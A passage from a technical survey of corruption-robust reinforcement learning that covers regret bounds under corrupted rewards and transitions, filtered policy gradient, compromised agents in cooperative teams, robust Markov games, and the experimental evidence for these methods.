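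Agents that share a single reward need even less coverage, because the data need to cover only the best joint policy. The learner can treat each joint action as one action of a single agent and run a pessimistic single-agent method. If the resulting policy falls short of the best joint policy by $\eta$, no agent can gain more than $\eta$ by deviating, because no deviation can beat the best joint policy. If the best joint policy visits each cell at most $1/c$ times as often as the cell appears in the data, pessimistic averages give a gap of order $H^2S\varepsilon/c$ in a finite game.

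This argument does not extend to Markov potential games in which the agents have different rewards. No published guarantee appears to cover corrupted transition data in those games, or in general-sum games with observed rewards. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) and *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) study a different kind of corruption, in which players depart from the prescribed learning algorithm.

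## Corruption while the agents are learning

Agents that learn from their own episodes can retry an action they are unsure about, but an adversary that corrupts early transitions can make a good action look so bad that they stop choosing it. Most of the theory of corruption during learning concerns a single agent.

### Natural policy gradient with bounded rewards

Zhang and colleagues analyse natural policy gradient for one agent when an adversary may corrupt a share ε of the episodes after seeing each outcome. The algorithm runs for $T$ iterations, each with three steps:

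1. Play a batch of episodes with the current policy, from starting points drawn from a fixed reset distribution $\nu$. Each episode supplies a state and action with feature vector $\phi$, and an estimate of their Q value.
2. Fit a weight vector $w_t$ of length at most $W$ by least squares, so that $\phi^{\top}w_t$ predicts these estimates.
3. Multiply each action's probability by $e^{\beta\phi^{\top}w_t}$ and rescale.

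The last step is the exponential-weights update with fitted Q values. Let $e_t$ be the mean squared error of the fit in iteration $t$. With discount factor $\gamma$ and $A$ actions, the average policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$\frac{W}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln A}{T}} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{4A\,c_\nu\,e_t}{(1-\gamma)^3}}.$$

The first term is the regret of exponential weights and vanishes as $T$ grows. The second term comes from the fitting errors. The constant $c_\nu$ can be as small as 1, but it is large if the reset distribution gives little or no probability to states that the best policy visits.

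If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, each false record can add only a limited amount to the squared loss that the fit minimises. A share $\varepsilon_t$ of false records in a batch therefore raises $e_t$ by at most a multiple of $\varepsilon_t$. The bound contains the square root of $e_t$, so the policy loses an amount of order

$$W\sqrt{\frac{A\,c_\nu\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^3}}.$$

This bound is largest when the adversary spreads its false episodes evenly over the iterations. If it corrupted whole batches instead, it could spoil only a fraction ε of the iterations, and the loss would be proportional to ε.

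The algorithm's settings do not depend on ε. This does not contradict the earlier result that a learner cannot in general infer ε from its data, because here the reset distribution guarantees coverage.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, the learned policy falls short by at least $\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}$. They leave open what the best rate between ε and $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is.

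In a finite problem, the learner can reach a rate proportional to ε by averaging the returns for each state and action. A false record affects only the cell it enters and the cell it replaces a record from. If one weights each cell's error by how often the learner samples the cell, the errors therefore add up to order $\varepsilon_t/(1-\gamma)$, ignoring logarithms. Switching to the states that the best policy visits costs a factor of at most $A c_\nu/(1-\gamma)$, and turning errors in Q values into lost reward costs another $1/(1-\gamma)$. The total is of order

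$$\frac{A\,c_\nu\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

This bound has no separate factor for the number of states, though $c_\nu$ may grow with it.

### Filtered Policy Gradient

Without a limit on false rewards, a single enormous one can ruin a least-squares fit. Zhang and colleagues' Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) replaces the fit with a robust regression method called SEVER, which works as follows:

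1. Fit the weights to all remaining records.
2. For each record, compute the gradient of its squared error, which is the direction in which that record pulls the weights.
3. Find the direction along which these gradients vary most, and score each record by its squared distance from the average gradient in that direction.
4. Stop if the average score is below a threshold. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, remove the records at or above it, and fit again.

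False records can distort the fit substantially only if their gradients are large or if many of those gradients point in the same direction. Either case produces unusual variation in some direction, which the filter detects. The filter can still miss small false gradients mixed in with genuine ones, so the mean squared error is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rather than $\varepsilon$, and the policy's loss is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.

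SEVER works only if the fraction of contaminated transitions in a batch is below some constant. The adversary can exceed that constant in some batches, but its total budget limits how many, and the cap on the length of $w_t$ limits the harm in each.

FPG's extra burden is justified only if genuine rewards have no known range. If they lie between 0 and 1, the learner can clip every reward to that range and use ordinary natural policy gradient with its $\sqrt\varepsilon$ guarantee. Maity and Mitra also allow unbounded false rewards, but build robust estimates of the Bellman update from one continuous stream of experience.

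Both policy-gradient guarantees assume a good reset distribution. Zhang and colleagues also study a version that explores on its own by adding bonuses for rarely visited features. This version requires the value of ε, and its loss is of order $d^2\varepsilon^{1/7}$. For $d = 10$, this expression is below 1 only if ε is below $10^{-14}$.

### Regret with a corruption budget

Other researchers bound the reward that an agent loses during learning, in terms of a total corruption budget $C$. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, gave the first such bound for corrupted transitions. For a finite problem it is of order

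$$(1+C)\sqrt K + C^2,$$

where $C$ counts corrupted episodes and the notation leaves out $S$, $A$, $H$ and logarithms. Their method runs several learners with different tolerance for corruption, and the more tolerant ones correct the others. The agent does not need to know $C$, but the bound is useless once $C$ reaches about $\sqrt K$, or 1,000 episodes in a million.

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removes the product of $C$ and $\sqrt K$. It also criticises measuring corruption by the number of corrupted episodes. If an adversary lowers the chance of a good outcome from 0.60 to 0.59 in each of 1,000 episodes, it has corrupted every episode, but the total change in probability is only 20, counting both the decrease for one outcome and the increase for the other.

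In *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) achieve regret of order $\sqrt K + C$ without knowing $C$. If $C$ were known, the learner could widen its confidence interval for a cell with $n$ visits by about $C/n$. These additions sum to about $C\ln K$ over all visits to the cell, which is why the corruption term is additive. Because $C$ is unknown, they run several learners that each assume a different value. The adversary may mislead a learner whose guess is too low, and a guess that is too high causes unnecessary exploration. Their method keeps the total regret close to that of a learner with a suitable guess.

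In *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023) obtain a regret bound of the same order even if an adversary chooses all the losses (negative rewards). However, they compare the agent with the best fixed policy in the corrupted episodes, whereas Wei and colleagues compare it with the best policy in the true environment. The two kinds of regret can differ by an amount of order $C$, where $C$ includes corrupted losses. Jin and colleagues also give a refined bound in which corrupted losses appear only under a square root, but corrupted transitions still add $C$. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) contains a bound of the form $U + \sqrt{UC}$ plus smaller terms, where $U$ is small if the best actions are clearly better than the others.

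For linear problems, Wei and colleagues give an efficient algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{(1+C)K}$ and an inefficient one with regret of order $\sqrt K + C$. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* also reaches order $\sqrt K + C$ by fitting a transition model that gives less weight to uncertain records. It includes a lower bound of order $HdC$ for linear problems whose total reward per episode is at most 1.

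If an adversary corrupts a constant share $\varepsilon$ of the $K$ episodes, then $C = \varepsilon K$. Dividing regret by $K$ gives the expected shortfall of a policy drawn at random from those the agent used. After this division, the $\sqrt K$ term goes to zero as $K$ grows, but the corruption term does not.

| Result | Problem | Order of regret | Remaining loss per episode if $C = \varepsilon K$ |
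|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Finite | $(1+C)\sqrt K + C^2$ | No useful bound |
| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* | Finite | $\sqrt K + C^2$ | No useful bound |
| Wei and colleagues | Finite | $\sqrt K + C$ | ε |
| Wei and colleagues, efficient algorithm | Linear | $\sqrt{(1+C)K}$ | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ |
| Jin and colleagues | Finite, any losses | $\sqrt K + C$ | ε |
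| *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* | General model class | $\sqrt K + C$ | ε |

The table leaves out factors that matter. In the finite problems that Wei and colleagues study, $C$ is multiplied by $SA$ and a power of $H$. With ten states, four actions and ε = 1%, $SA\varepsilon$ is 0.4 even before including the power of $H$, while the total reward for an episode is at most 1.

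### Adversarial transitions in every episode

If the adversary may choose every transition law in every episode, $C$ is of order $K$ and these bounds guarantee nothing. The agent can still try to match the best fixed policy in hindsight, but this can take a number of episodes exponential in $H$.

A game with two states and two actions at each step shows why. One state is on track and the other is off track. The right action keeps the agent on track, and a wrong one takes it off track for the rest of the episode. An agent still on track at the end has a slightly better than even chance of a reward, while any other agent has an even chance. In a fixed environment, the agent can learn which state is on track and find the right actions one step at a time. But if an adversary randomly swaps the names of the two states at every step of every episode, the states the agent sees are pure noise. It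 then has to test complete sequences of actions, of which there are $2^H$.

Jin and colleagues cite Tian and others' lower bound on regret, which is of order $\min\{K, \sqrt{2^H K}\}$. For $H = 30$, the average regret cannot fall to 0.1 before about $10^{11}$ episodes, ignoring constants. If the agent could observe the complete transition law after each episode, it would need far less data, but the computation would still be hard.

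*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) gives a better guarantee when only $\Lambda$ fixed steps of each episode are adversarial. An attacker-controlled router on an otherwise reliable network would fit this model. A corruption budget handles this case badly because one fully adversarial step per episode makes $C$ proportional to the number of episodes $K$.

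The method separates what the adversary can change from what it cannot. For each adversarial step, the learner records the state, the action and the next state. Given these, the probabilities of what happens up to the next adversarial step depend only on the agent's policy and the stable transition laws. The learner can therefore optimise over these conditional probabilities, which stay the same from episode to episode, and treat the adversary's part as a changing loss.

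If the adversarial steps are consecutive, the regret is of order

$$H\sqrt{K(SA)^{\Lambda+1}}.$$

With ten states, four actions and ten steps, the average regret falls below 1 after about 160,000 episodes for one adversarial step and 260 million for three, ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret grows with a higher power of $S$ when the adversarial steps are not consecutive. If the agent does not know which steps are adversarial, a general reduction still works, but regret grows as $K^{2/3}$.

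Low regret in this sense does not guarantee high reward. If the adversary always sends the agent to a state that gives no reward, the best fixed policy also gets no reward, so the regret is zero.

The exponential lower bound matters for games even without an adversary, because when other agents change their policies, the transitions that one agent faces change too, possibly at every step. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) compares a player's reward with the value of the game, which the player can secure against any opponent, rather than with the best fixed policy. The transition law itself is fixed in that work.

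### Several learners in a one-step game

In a one-step game, which has no transitions to corrupt, players may still depart from the learning algorithm or receive false payoffs. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* measures a player's departure by $D_i$, the total absolute difference between the action probabilities the algorithm recommends and those the player uses. If the algorithm recommends one action with probability 1 and the player instead uses another with probability 1, that adds 2 to $D_i$.

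All players use an optimistic form of exponential weights whose step size shrinks when the observed payoffs vary a lot. They do not need to know how much anyone deviates. In a two-player zero-sum game where the players have $A_1$ and $A_2$ actions, player 1's regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\big(\ln(A_1A_2) + D_1 + D_2\big)\ln A_1} + D_1.$$

If each player has two actions and player 2 deviates by $D_2 = 100$, player 1's regret bound is about 8 when it follows the algorithm, ignoring constants. If player 1 deviates by 100 and player 2 does not, player 1's bound is about 108. Players therefore have a reason to follow the algorithm, because their own deviations raise their regret bounds much more than their opponents' deviations do.

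Adding the two regrets gives an equilibrium gap of order $(D_1+D_2)/T$ for average play, ignoring logarithms. A player that deviates completely in a constant share ε of the rounds can therefore leave a gap of order ε however long the game lasts. The same is true of false payoffs. Their effect on regret grows only as the square root of the total falsification if regret is also measured with the false payoffs, but the bound is linear in that total if regret is measured with the true payoffs.

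In games with more players, the paper bounds swap regret, the most that a player could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another. Low swap regret for every player gives an approximate correlated equilibrium. The bound again depends on the square root of the other players' deviations and linearly on the player's own. The paper also proves lower bounds, including one showing that the linear dependence on a player's own deviations is unavoidable.

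*Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) has a similar square-root penalty for an opponent's deviations. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* uses the same measure of deviation but studies whether the policies themselves converge, not just their averages.

### What a Markov game would require

Players of a Markov game could run these dynamics separately in each state at each step, as they can with other low-regret methods, but the guarantees assume that each player observes the expected payoff of every action. In live play, a player sees only one reward and one next state. Estimating the expected payoffs from these samples brings the average regret back to order $1/\sqrt T$.

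The payoffs at one step also include value estimates for the next. If those estimates are wrong by $e$ on average, the total falsification at the earlier step is about $eT$, and the adversary has caused it without altering any record at that step. An extension would have to limit how these errors add up over the $H$ steps and ensure that players visit each relevant state often enough, even if the adversary steers them elsewhere.

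The proof for zero-sum games relies on the players' regrets adding up to at least zero, which holds when their payoffs are exact opposites. Separate value estimates in a Markov game need not be opposites, and false payoffs can also break this condition. The multi-player analysis uses swap regret, which is never negative, so it may be a better starting point even for two players.

### Hidden compromised agents

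*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team in which a central learner plans the joint action, but an unknown, fixed group of agents may replace their own parts of it. "Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for components that behave arbitrarily while appearing to work. The learner observes the planned action, the reward and the next state, but not which agents are compromised or what they did.

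The goal is to learn the policy with the highest value against the worst replacements. If the compromised agents see the plan before they act, the possible outcomes for each state and planned action are the outcomes of their alternative actions and any mixtures of these. The compromised agents can choose independently for each state and planned action, so the problem is rectangular and a deterministic policy is enough. If they must act without seeing the plan, the team may need to randomise.

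Unlike the $R$-set, this model does not limit how often the replacements occur. The compromised agents may interfere at every step, so a bound based on a corruption budget does not help either.

Sun and Wang define security regret as the total shortfall in worst-case value. It equals the shortfall against the replacements that actually occurred plus a response gap, $D_K$, which measures how much worse the replacements could have been. In general, no learner can control the response gap.

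A one-step game shows why. Agent 1 chooses 0 or 1. Agent 2, which is compromised, has a harmless action that gives the team a reward of 1 whatever agent 1 does. Its harmful action gives 1 if agent 1's choice matches a hidden bit and 0 otherwise. If agent 2 takes the harmless action in all $K$ episodes, the learner never discovers the bit. When agent 1 chooses 0 with probability $p$, its worst-case value is $p$ if the bit is 0 and $1-p$ if the bit is 1, while the best policy guarantees 1 in both cases. The two shortfalls add up to 1 per episode, so security regret is at least $K/2$ for one of the two bits, even though the team received full reward throughout. Sun and Wang's theorem gives the same lower bound.

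Their algorithm has expected security regret of order

$$H^2S\sqrt{AK} + \mathbb{E}[D_K],$$

where $A$ is the number of joint actions. It relies on an oracle for a difficult optimisation problem, and they give no efficient way to build one. With two agents, two actions each, ten states and ten steps, the first term with its stated constants and logarithms falls below 1 per episode only after about $10^{13}$ episodes. $D_K$ is zero if the compromised agents always do their worst. Training against a strong test attacker is therefore more informative than a long record of good performance.

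### How cheaply an attacker can mislead undefended learners

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) shows that an attacker who can alter both rewards and actions can steer any group of learners with sub-linear regret towards a policy of the attacker's choice. The total alteration grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average alteration per step goes to zero. The attacker does not need to know the environment or the learning algorithm in advance. An attacker who can alter only rewards or only actions cannot always do this, even with full knowledge of the game.

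Whether a regret bound of order $\sqrt K + C$ rules out such small attacks on a defended learner depends on how $C$ is measured. Wei and colleagues and Jin and colleagues count the largest change the adversary prepares for any state and action, whether or not the learner goes there. Liu and Lai count only changes that take effect, so the same attack could be small by their measure and still have a $C$ proportional to $K$. For the model-based method in the table, $C$ counts changes to transitions at the actions the agent takes, so the method gives meaningful protection against sparse transition attacks, but only for a single learner with known rewards and an adversary that cannot create impossible next states.

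### Zero-sum Markov games with live corruption

Nika and colleagues ended their 2024 paper by proposing future work on two-player zero-sum Markov games in which each round's rewards and transitions are corrupted with probability ε while the agents are learning. No published paper appears to have solved this problem, and their 2026 work again uses recorded data.

For a finite game, existing techniques seem to give an answer if one learner controls both players during training and knows an upper bound on ε. Suppose at most $C = \varepsilon K$ episodes are corrupt. The learner keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each joint action's value. After $n$ visits, it raises the upper estimate and reduces the lower one by $H\min\{1, C/n\}$, in addition to the usual allowance for sampling error. In every state, it computes a CCE of the one-step game in which player 1 maximises the upper estimate and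 player 2 minimises the lower one. The players use the resulting joint policy in the next episode.

As with pessimistic learning from recorded data, the difference between the upper and lower values at the start bounds the equilibrium gap, here that of the two players' separate policies. This difference is at most a multiple of the allowances along the path of play. Over all visits to one cell, the corruption allowances sum to at most

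$$H\,C\,\big(1+\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big).$$

There are $HSA_1A_2$ cells over the $H$ steps. Adding them up and dividing by $K$ leaves an average gap of order

$$H^2SA_1A_2\,\varepsilon\,\big(1+\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big),$$

plus sampling terms that vanish as $K$ grows. Corrupt episodes may take the players off the expected path, but this adds only a smaller term. The argument allows the adversary to choose which episodes to corrupt after seeing their outcomes, so it covers more than the random corruption that Nika and colleagues describe. With rewards rescaled to total at most 1, the bound has the same form as the single-agent lower bound $HdC$, apart from the logarithm.

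This sketch does not cover linear games with very many states, learners that do not know ε, or players that train independently. In the linear setting, even the efficient algorithm for a single agent leaves a loss of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Independent players would not see each other's actions, so they could not keep separate estimates for each joint action.

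## The size of the bounds and the experimental evidence

Most of the guarantees so far give only the order of a bound, so numbers calculated from them are rough. They are still enough to show at which corruption levels a guarantee limits the damage at all.

### Corrupted datasets in numbers

The table evaluates the results of Nika and colleagues for linear games with unlimited data, using ten steps and ten features and dropping the logarithms. The coverage constants are the same as before, $\kappa = c_1 = 1/d$ and $c_2 = 1/\sqrt d$, and all other constants are set to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the two players' possible gains in a zero-sum game add up to at most 10, so an upper bound of 10 or more is uninformative.

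| Result | Order of the gap | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.01% | ε = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm | $Hd\varepsilon$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Uniform coverage | $H^2d\varepsilon$ | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Coverage of the clean data only | $H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 316 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| The same, with a minimum feature length | $H^2d^3\varepsilon$ | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

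The bound for uniform coverage is informative only if ε is below 1%. With coverage of the clean data alone, ε must be below 0.001%, or below 0.01% for the variant with a minimum feature length. The bounds for these last two cases still lack a complete proof for general linear games.

At ε = 1%, the lower bound with its constant set to 1 is a tenth of the possible range. That overstates the bound, because the construction behind it gives about $Hd\varepsilon/8$, or 0.125. For the hardest games at this corruption level, the theory therefore places the best achievable gap between about 0.1 and the maximum of 10.

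A game with ten features is very small, since a finite game with two states and two actions per player already has $d = 8$. With ten states and the same number of actions, $d$ is 40, and the limits on ε fall to one record in 400 for uniform coverage, one in 6.4 million for the square-root bound and one in 640,000 for its linear variant.

If the adversary may concentrate its false records on one step of the game, every limit falls by another factor of ten.

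Sampling error adds a further term to the square-root bound, $H^2d^{3/2}/\sqrt K$, which for $d = 10$ drops below 10 only after 100,000 episodes. Those episodes contain a million records, of which the adversary may falsify fewer than ten. The linear variant tolerates ten times as many false records, but its sampling term drops below 10 only after 100 million episodes.

Finite games allow tighter bounds. The bound for plain averages derived earlier, $H^2d\varepsilon/c_1$, assumes coverage of the clean data only and is informative up to ε = 0.1%. In the two-player example with 250 records per joint action and ε = 1%, the adversary can shift one cell's average by 0.04, so the general argument limits the sum of the players' gains to 0.08. The most harmful attack on a single cell lowers the recorded chance after (bottom, right) from 0.60 to 0.56 and leaves a gap of about 0.03, so the bound in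 this small game is less than three times the actual damage.

The bounds are weakest for preference data. One example has two agents whose possible gains add up to at most 20, again with ten steps, ten features and coverage constants of 1/10. In the summary table of Nika and colleagues' 2026 paper, the bound for uniform coverage is informative up to ε = 5%. The table leaves out an exponential factor, however, and with that factor included, the bound is informative only if fewer than one pair of episodes in ten million is contaminated. Under unilateral coverage, the stated bound is informative only for ε below 0.00008%, even without the exponential constant it omits.

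### Why the figure for a contaminated environment is smaller

For the $R$-set with $R$ = 1%, the price of robustness is at most $RH(H-1)/2 = 0.45$ out of 10. This bound is not directly comparable to the much larger, vacuous bound for a dataset with ε = 1%. The first limits how much reward a fixed joint policy can lose when the environment departs from a model the agents know, whereas the dataset bound limits how much agents could gain by deviating in an unchanged environment that they have misjudged.

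The adversaries also differ. The one in the $R$-set controls 1% of the probability at every state and joint action and cannot move any of that share elsewhere. The one that edits a dataset can make all its changes at the rarest joint action, which produces the factor $d$. If it could instead falsify at most 1% of the next states in each cell, an average at step $h$ would be wrong by at most $0.01(H-h)$. These errors would add up to at most 0.45 over the episode, so the gap would be at most 0.9, about a tenth of $H^2d\varepsilon$.

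More data helps in only one of the two problems. Under Jiao and Li's bound for robust Q-FTRL, a game with two states and two actions per player needs about 80,000 simulator queries to reduce the robust gap to 1 and eight million to reduce it to 0.1. The 0.45 remains because it is a property of the environment. When the dataset is corrupted, the error in the policies themselves remains, however many records there are.

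### Filtered Policy Gradient on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) on six MuJoCo tasks, in which a single agent controls a simulated robot. Their practical version adds the SEVER filter to TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a common deep-learning relative of natural policy gradient. The adversary corrupted 1% of the training episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by a factor between 1 and 64. Zhang and colleagues used the most damaging factor against each algorithm and repeated each run with three random seeds.

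Plain TRPO failed completely in all six tasks at factor 64. With or without an attack, FPG performed about as well as TRPO did without one. In a demonstration with factor 100, a simulated cheetah learned to run backwards with TRPO and forwards with FPG.

FPG's theory allows false transitions as well as false rewards, but this attack changed only rewards. The theorem also assumes Q values that are linear in known features, finitely many actions and a good reset distribution, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks do not meet its assumptions. Even if they did, the theorem would guarantee nothing at ε = 1%. With a discount factor of 0.99 and all other constants set to 1, its bound on the lost reward is more than 3,000, while the total discounted reward is at most 100. FPG did far better than its guarantee, though against one simple kind of attack.

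Clipping every reward to its normal range might also have worked. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, plain TRPO learned well when the factor was 1, 2 or 4, which fits the theorem that natural policy gradient tolerates false rewards of limited size. The comparison with unprotected TRPO does not show whether the filter has any benefit beyond clipping.

### Robust Nash iteration in a worst-case environment

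*Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) studies games that never end, in which each agent seeks a high average reward per step. Its robust Nash iteration repeatedly computes worst-case values and solves for a Nash equilibrium in every state. The paper compares this method with ordinary Nash iteration on a randomly generated game with 20 states and five actions. Five states gave high rewards and fifteen gave low ones, and play tended to stay within whichever of these two groups it was in.

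The environment could depart from its model within a KL ball of radius 0.01. By the approximation given earlier, this lowers the expected value of the next state by about 14% of its standard deviation. Against the worst law in the ball, player 1's average reward rose steadily during training and settled at a high level under the robust method, but stayed lower under the ordinary method. Roch and Wang present these results only as curves.

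This experiment uses planning with a known model, so it tests no bound on sample size. Its score is also one player's worst-case reward, which can rise just because the other players have become easier opponents. A theorem guarantees that the method converges to a robust equilibrium if every state remains reachable under all policies and laws, and if the game meets further conditions, as cooperative and potential games do. The description of the experiment does not show that the random game meets them.

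The result may not carry over to the $R$-set, where, by the same argument as for discounted games, a robust equilibrium for average reward has the same policies as an ordinary equilibrium with discount factor $1-R$. In a second comparison, still with the KL ball, Roch and Wang found that robust policies trained with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99 earned a lower worst-case average reward than those trained for average reward. The difference shrank as the discount factor approached 1.

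They also measured the equilibrium gap directly when testing another algorithm, robust TD descent, which adjusts policies by gradient steps. The test used 30 random games with two players, two states and two actions, in which each transition probability could vary within a fixed interval. Over 600 iterations, the average robust gap fell towards zero. This result is better than the algorithm's theorem guarantees, because the theorem only establishes convergence to a stationary point of a smoothed objective, which need not be an equilibrium.

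### Robust value factorisation for teams

Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, train teams of agents that share one reward but each see only their own observations. Value factorisation builds the team's Q function from one Q function per agent, so that when each agent chooses its own best action, the team takes its best joint action. VDN adds the individual values, QMIX combines them through an increasing function, and QTRAN learns a separate joint value with consistency conditions.

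If each agent guards against its own worst environment, the agents' individual choices may no longer match the joint choice. Qu and colleagues therefore evaluate all agents in the environment that is worst for the team, and prove that this preserves the match. They built versions of all three methods for total-variation balls and for the $R$-set.

Their main test simulates heating and cooling in buildings. Agents trained in one season or climate were tested in another. GroupDR, an earlier robust method, trains on several environments and optimises for the worst of them. The table gives normalised rewards, averaged over five training runs, with standard errors.

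| Shift and training method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| New season, ordinary | 0.877 ± 0.012 | 0.895 ± 0.008 | 0.816 ± 0.036 |
| New season, GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.040 | 0.499 ± 0.022 | 0.508 ± 0.048 |
| New season, total variation | 0.898 ± 0.008 | 0.916 ± 0.006 | 0.861 ± 0.006 |
| New season, $R$-set | 0.869 ± 0.013 | 0.911 ± 0.005 | 0.825 ± 0.028 |
| New season and climate, ordinary | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.654 ± 0.066 |
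| New season and climate, GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.056 | 0.383 ± 0.053 | 0.520 ± 0.049 |
| New season and climate, total variation | 0.627 ± 0.049 | 0.520 ± 0.048 | 0.733 ± 0.026 |
| New season and climate, $R$-set | 0.551 ± 0.039 | 0.500 ± 0.075 | 0.682 ± 0.026 |

Total variation beat ordinary training in all six comparisons, by 2% to 6% for a new season and by 9% to 43% when the climate changed too. The $R$-set did worse than ordinary training in one comparison and better by 1% to 25% in the others. With five runs per method, many of these differences are uncertain. When both the season and the climate changed, the $R$-set's advantages for QMIX and QTRAN were smaller than the standard error of at least one of the two averages being compared.

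The $R$-set version is simpler than it looks. Qu and colleagues assume a fail state worth zero, so the worst-case term vanishes and the training target becomes

$$r + \gamma(1-R)\,Q(\text{next history, best joint action}).$$

This is ordinary training with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$ in place of $\gamma$, so the experiment tests whether a lower discount factor helps. Qu and colleagues chose the size of the uncertainty set by validation on two shifted environments, which gave the robust methods information that training in a single environment does not provide.

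Their theorem states that the robust values are lower bounds on the true values if the test environment lies inside the uncertainty set. The theorem applies to exact values, while the experiments use neural networks. Choosing the set by validation also does not guarantee that a new climate lies inside it.

Qu and colleagues ran a second test in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which a small team fights computer-controlled enemies. They added random noise to the enemy positions that the agents observed. Robust training with a small $R$ raised the share of battles won, but the benefit shrank again for larger $R$. The theorem almost certainly does not apply here, because the noise affects every observation, whereas an $R$-set with small $R$ allows a departure from the model only a small part of the time. The noise also breaks the assumption that the team's combined observations reveal the full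 state.

### Training with induced agent faults

In MARTA, a fault-training method, the Switcher chooses when an agent fails and the Adversary controls the failing agent. Mguni and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of cooperative task: steering through road junctions, collecting food, chasing a target and fighting StarCraft battles. During testing, an agent failed with a fixed probability at each time step and then acted either randomly or as harmfully as possible.

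Adding MARTA to QMIX raised the final return by 11.1% at the junctions, 21.4% in the chase and 44.6% in food collection. In StarCraft, the gain was 114.9% on the three-unit map and 9.3% on the eight-unit map. One failure does more harm in a small team, so preparing for it helps more. When MARTA was added to VDN, the gains were 37.8% at the junctions and 116.7% on the three-unit map.

Part of the benefit comes from timing. At the junctions, the Switcher concentrated its faults at intersections and at entry and exit points. When Mguni and colleagues replaced it with random triggering in the chase task, performance was much worse. They also compared MARTA with EIR, a method for teams that may contain adversarial members. MARTA and EIR performed about equally when only one particular agent could fail, but MARTA did better when any agent could fail at any moment. These results come from three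 random seeds and use the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to make noisy methods look better than they are.

The convergence theorems for MARTA cover tables and linear functions, and Mguni and colleagues state that the theorems do not extend directly to the deep networks they tested. The theorems also concern the game against the Switcher and the Adversary, so they do not bound performance when the faults at deployment differ from those in training.

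Apart from their effect on immediate rewards, faults of this kind stay inside the $R$-set, so a policy with a guarantee for that set would have had a guaranteed minimum reward in the tests with a matching fault rate. Mguni and colleagues did not test such a policy. It might well have scored lower than MARTA, because protection against the $R$-set only makes agents discount future rewards more heavily, while MARTA lets them practise responding to a failed teammate.

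### No tests with corrupted game data

No published experiment appears to test the algorithms that learn equilibria from corrupted datasets. Neither Nika and colleagues' 2024 paper on zero-sum games nor their 2026 paper on preference data reports an experiment in its main text. The studies above corrupt a single agent's rewards during learning, or change the environment or the agents' behaviour after training, but none of them alters recorded transitions of a game.

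The reason may be practical for the two algorithms in the 2026 paper that look for a Nash equilibrium, because they search over all joint policies. The zero-sum algorithm doesn't have this problem. In a small finite game, it only has to compute averages or regressions and solve two matrix games per state and step, and the equilibrium gap of the result is easy to compute exactly.

A useful test would direct the whole budget of false records at the rarest relevant joint action, then compare the algorithm with plain least squares and with the same algorithm without bonuses. In the earlier example with uneven data, the bonuses slightly increased the gap but made the certificate valid. Nobody has measured whether this trade-off is better or worse in larger games.
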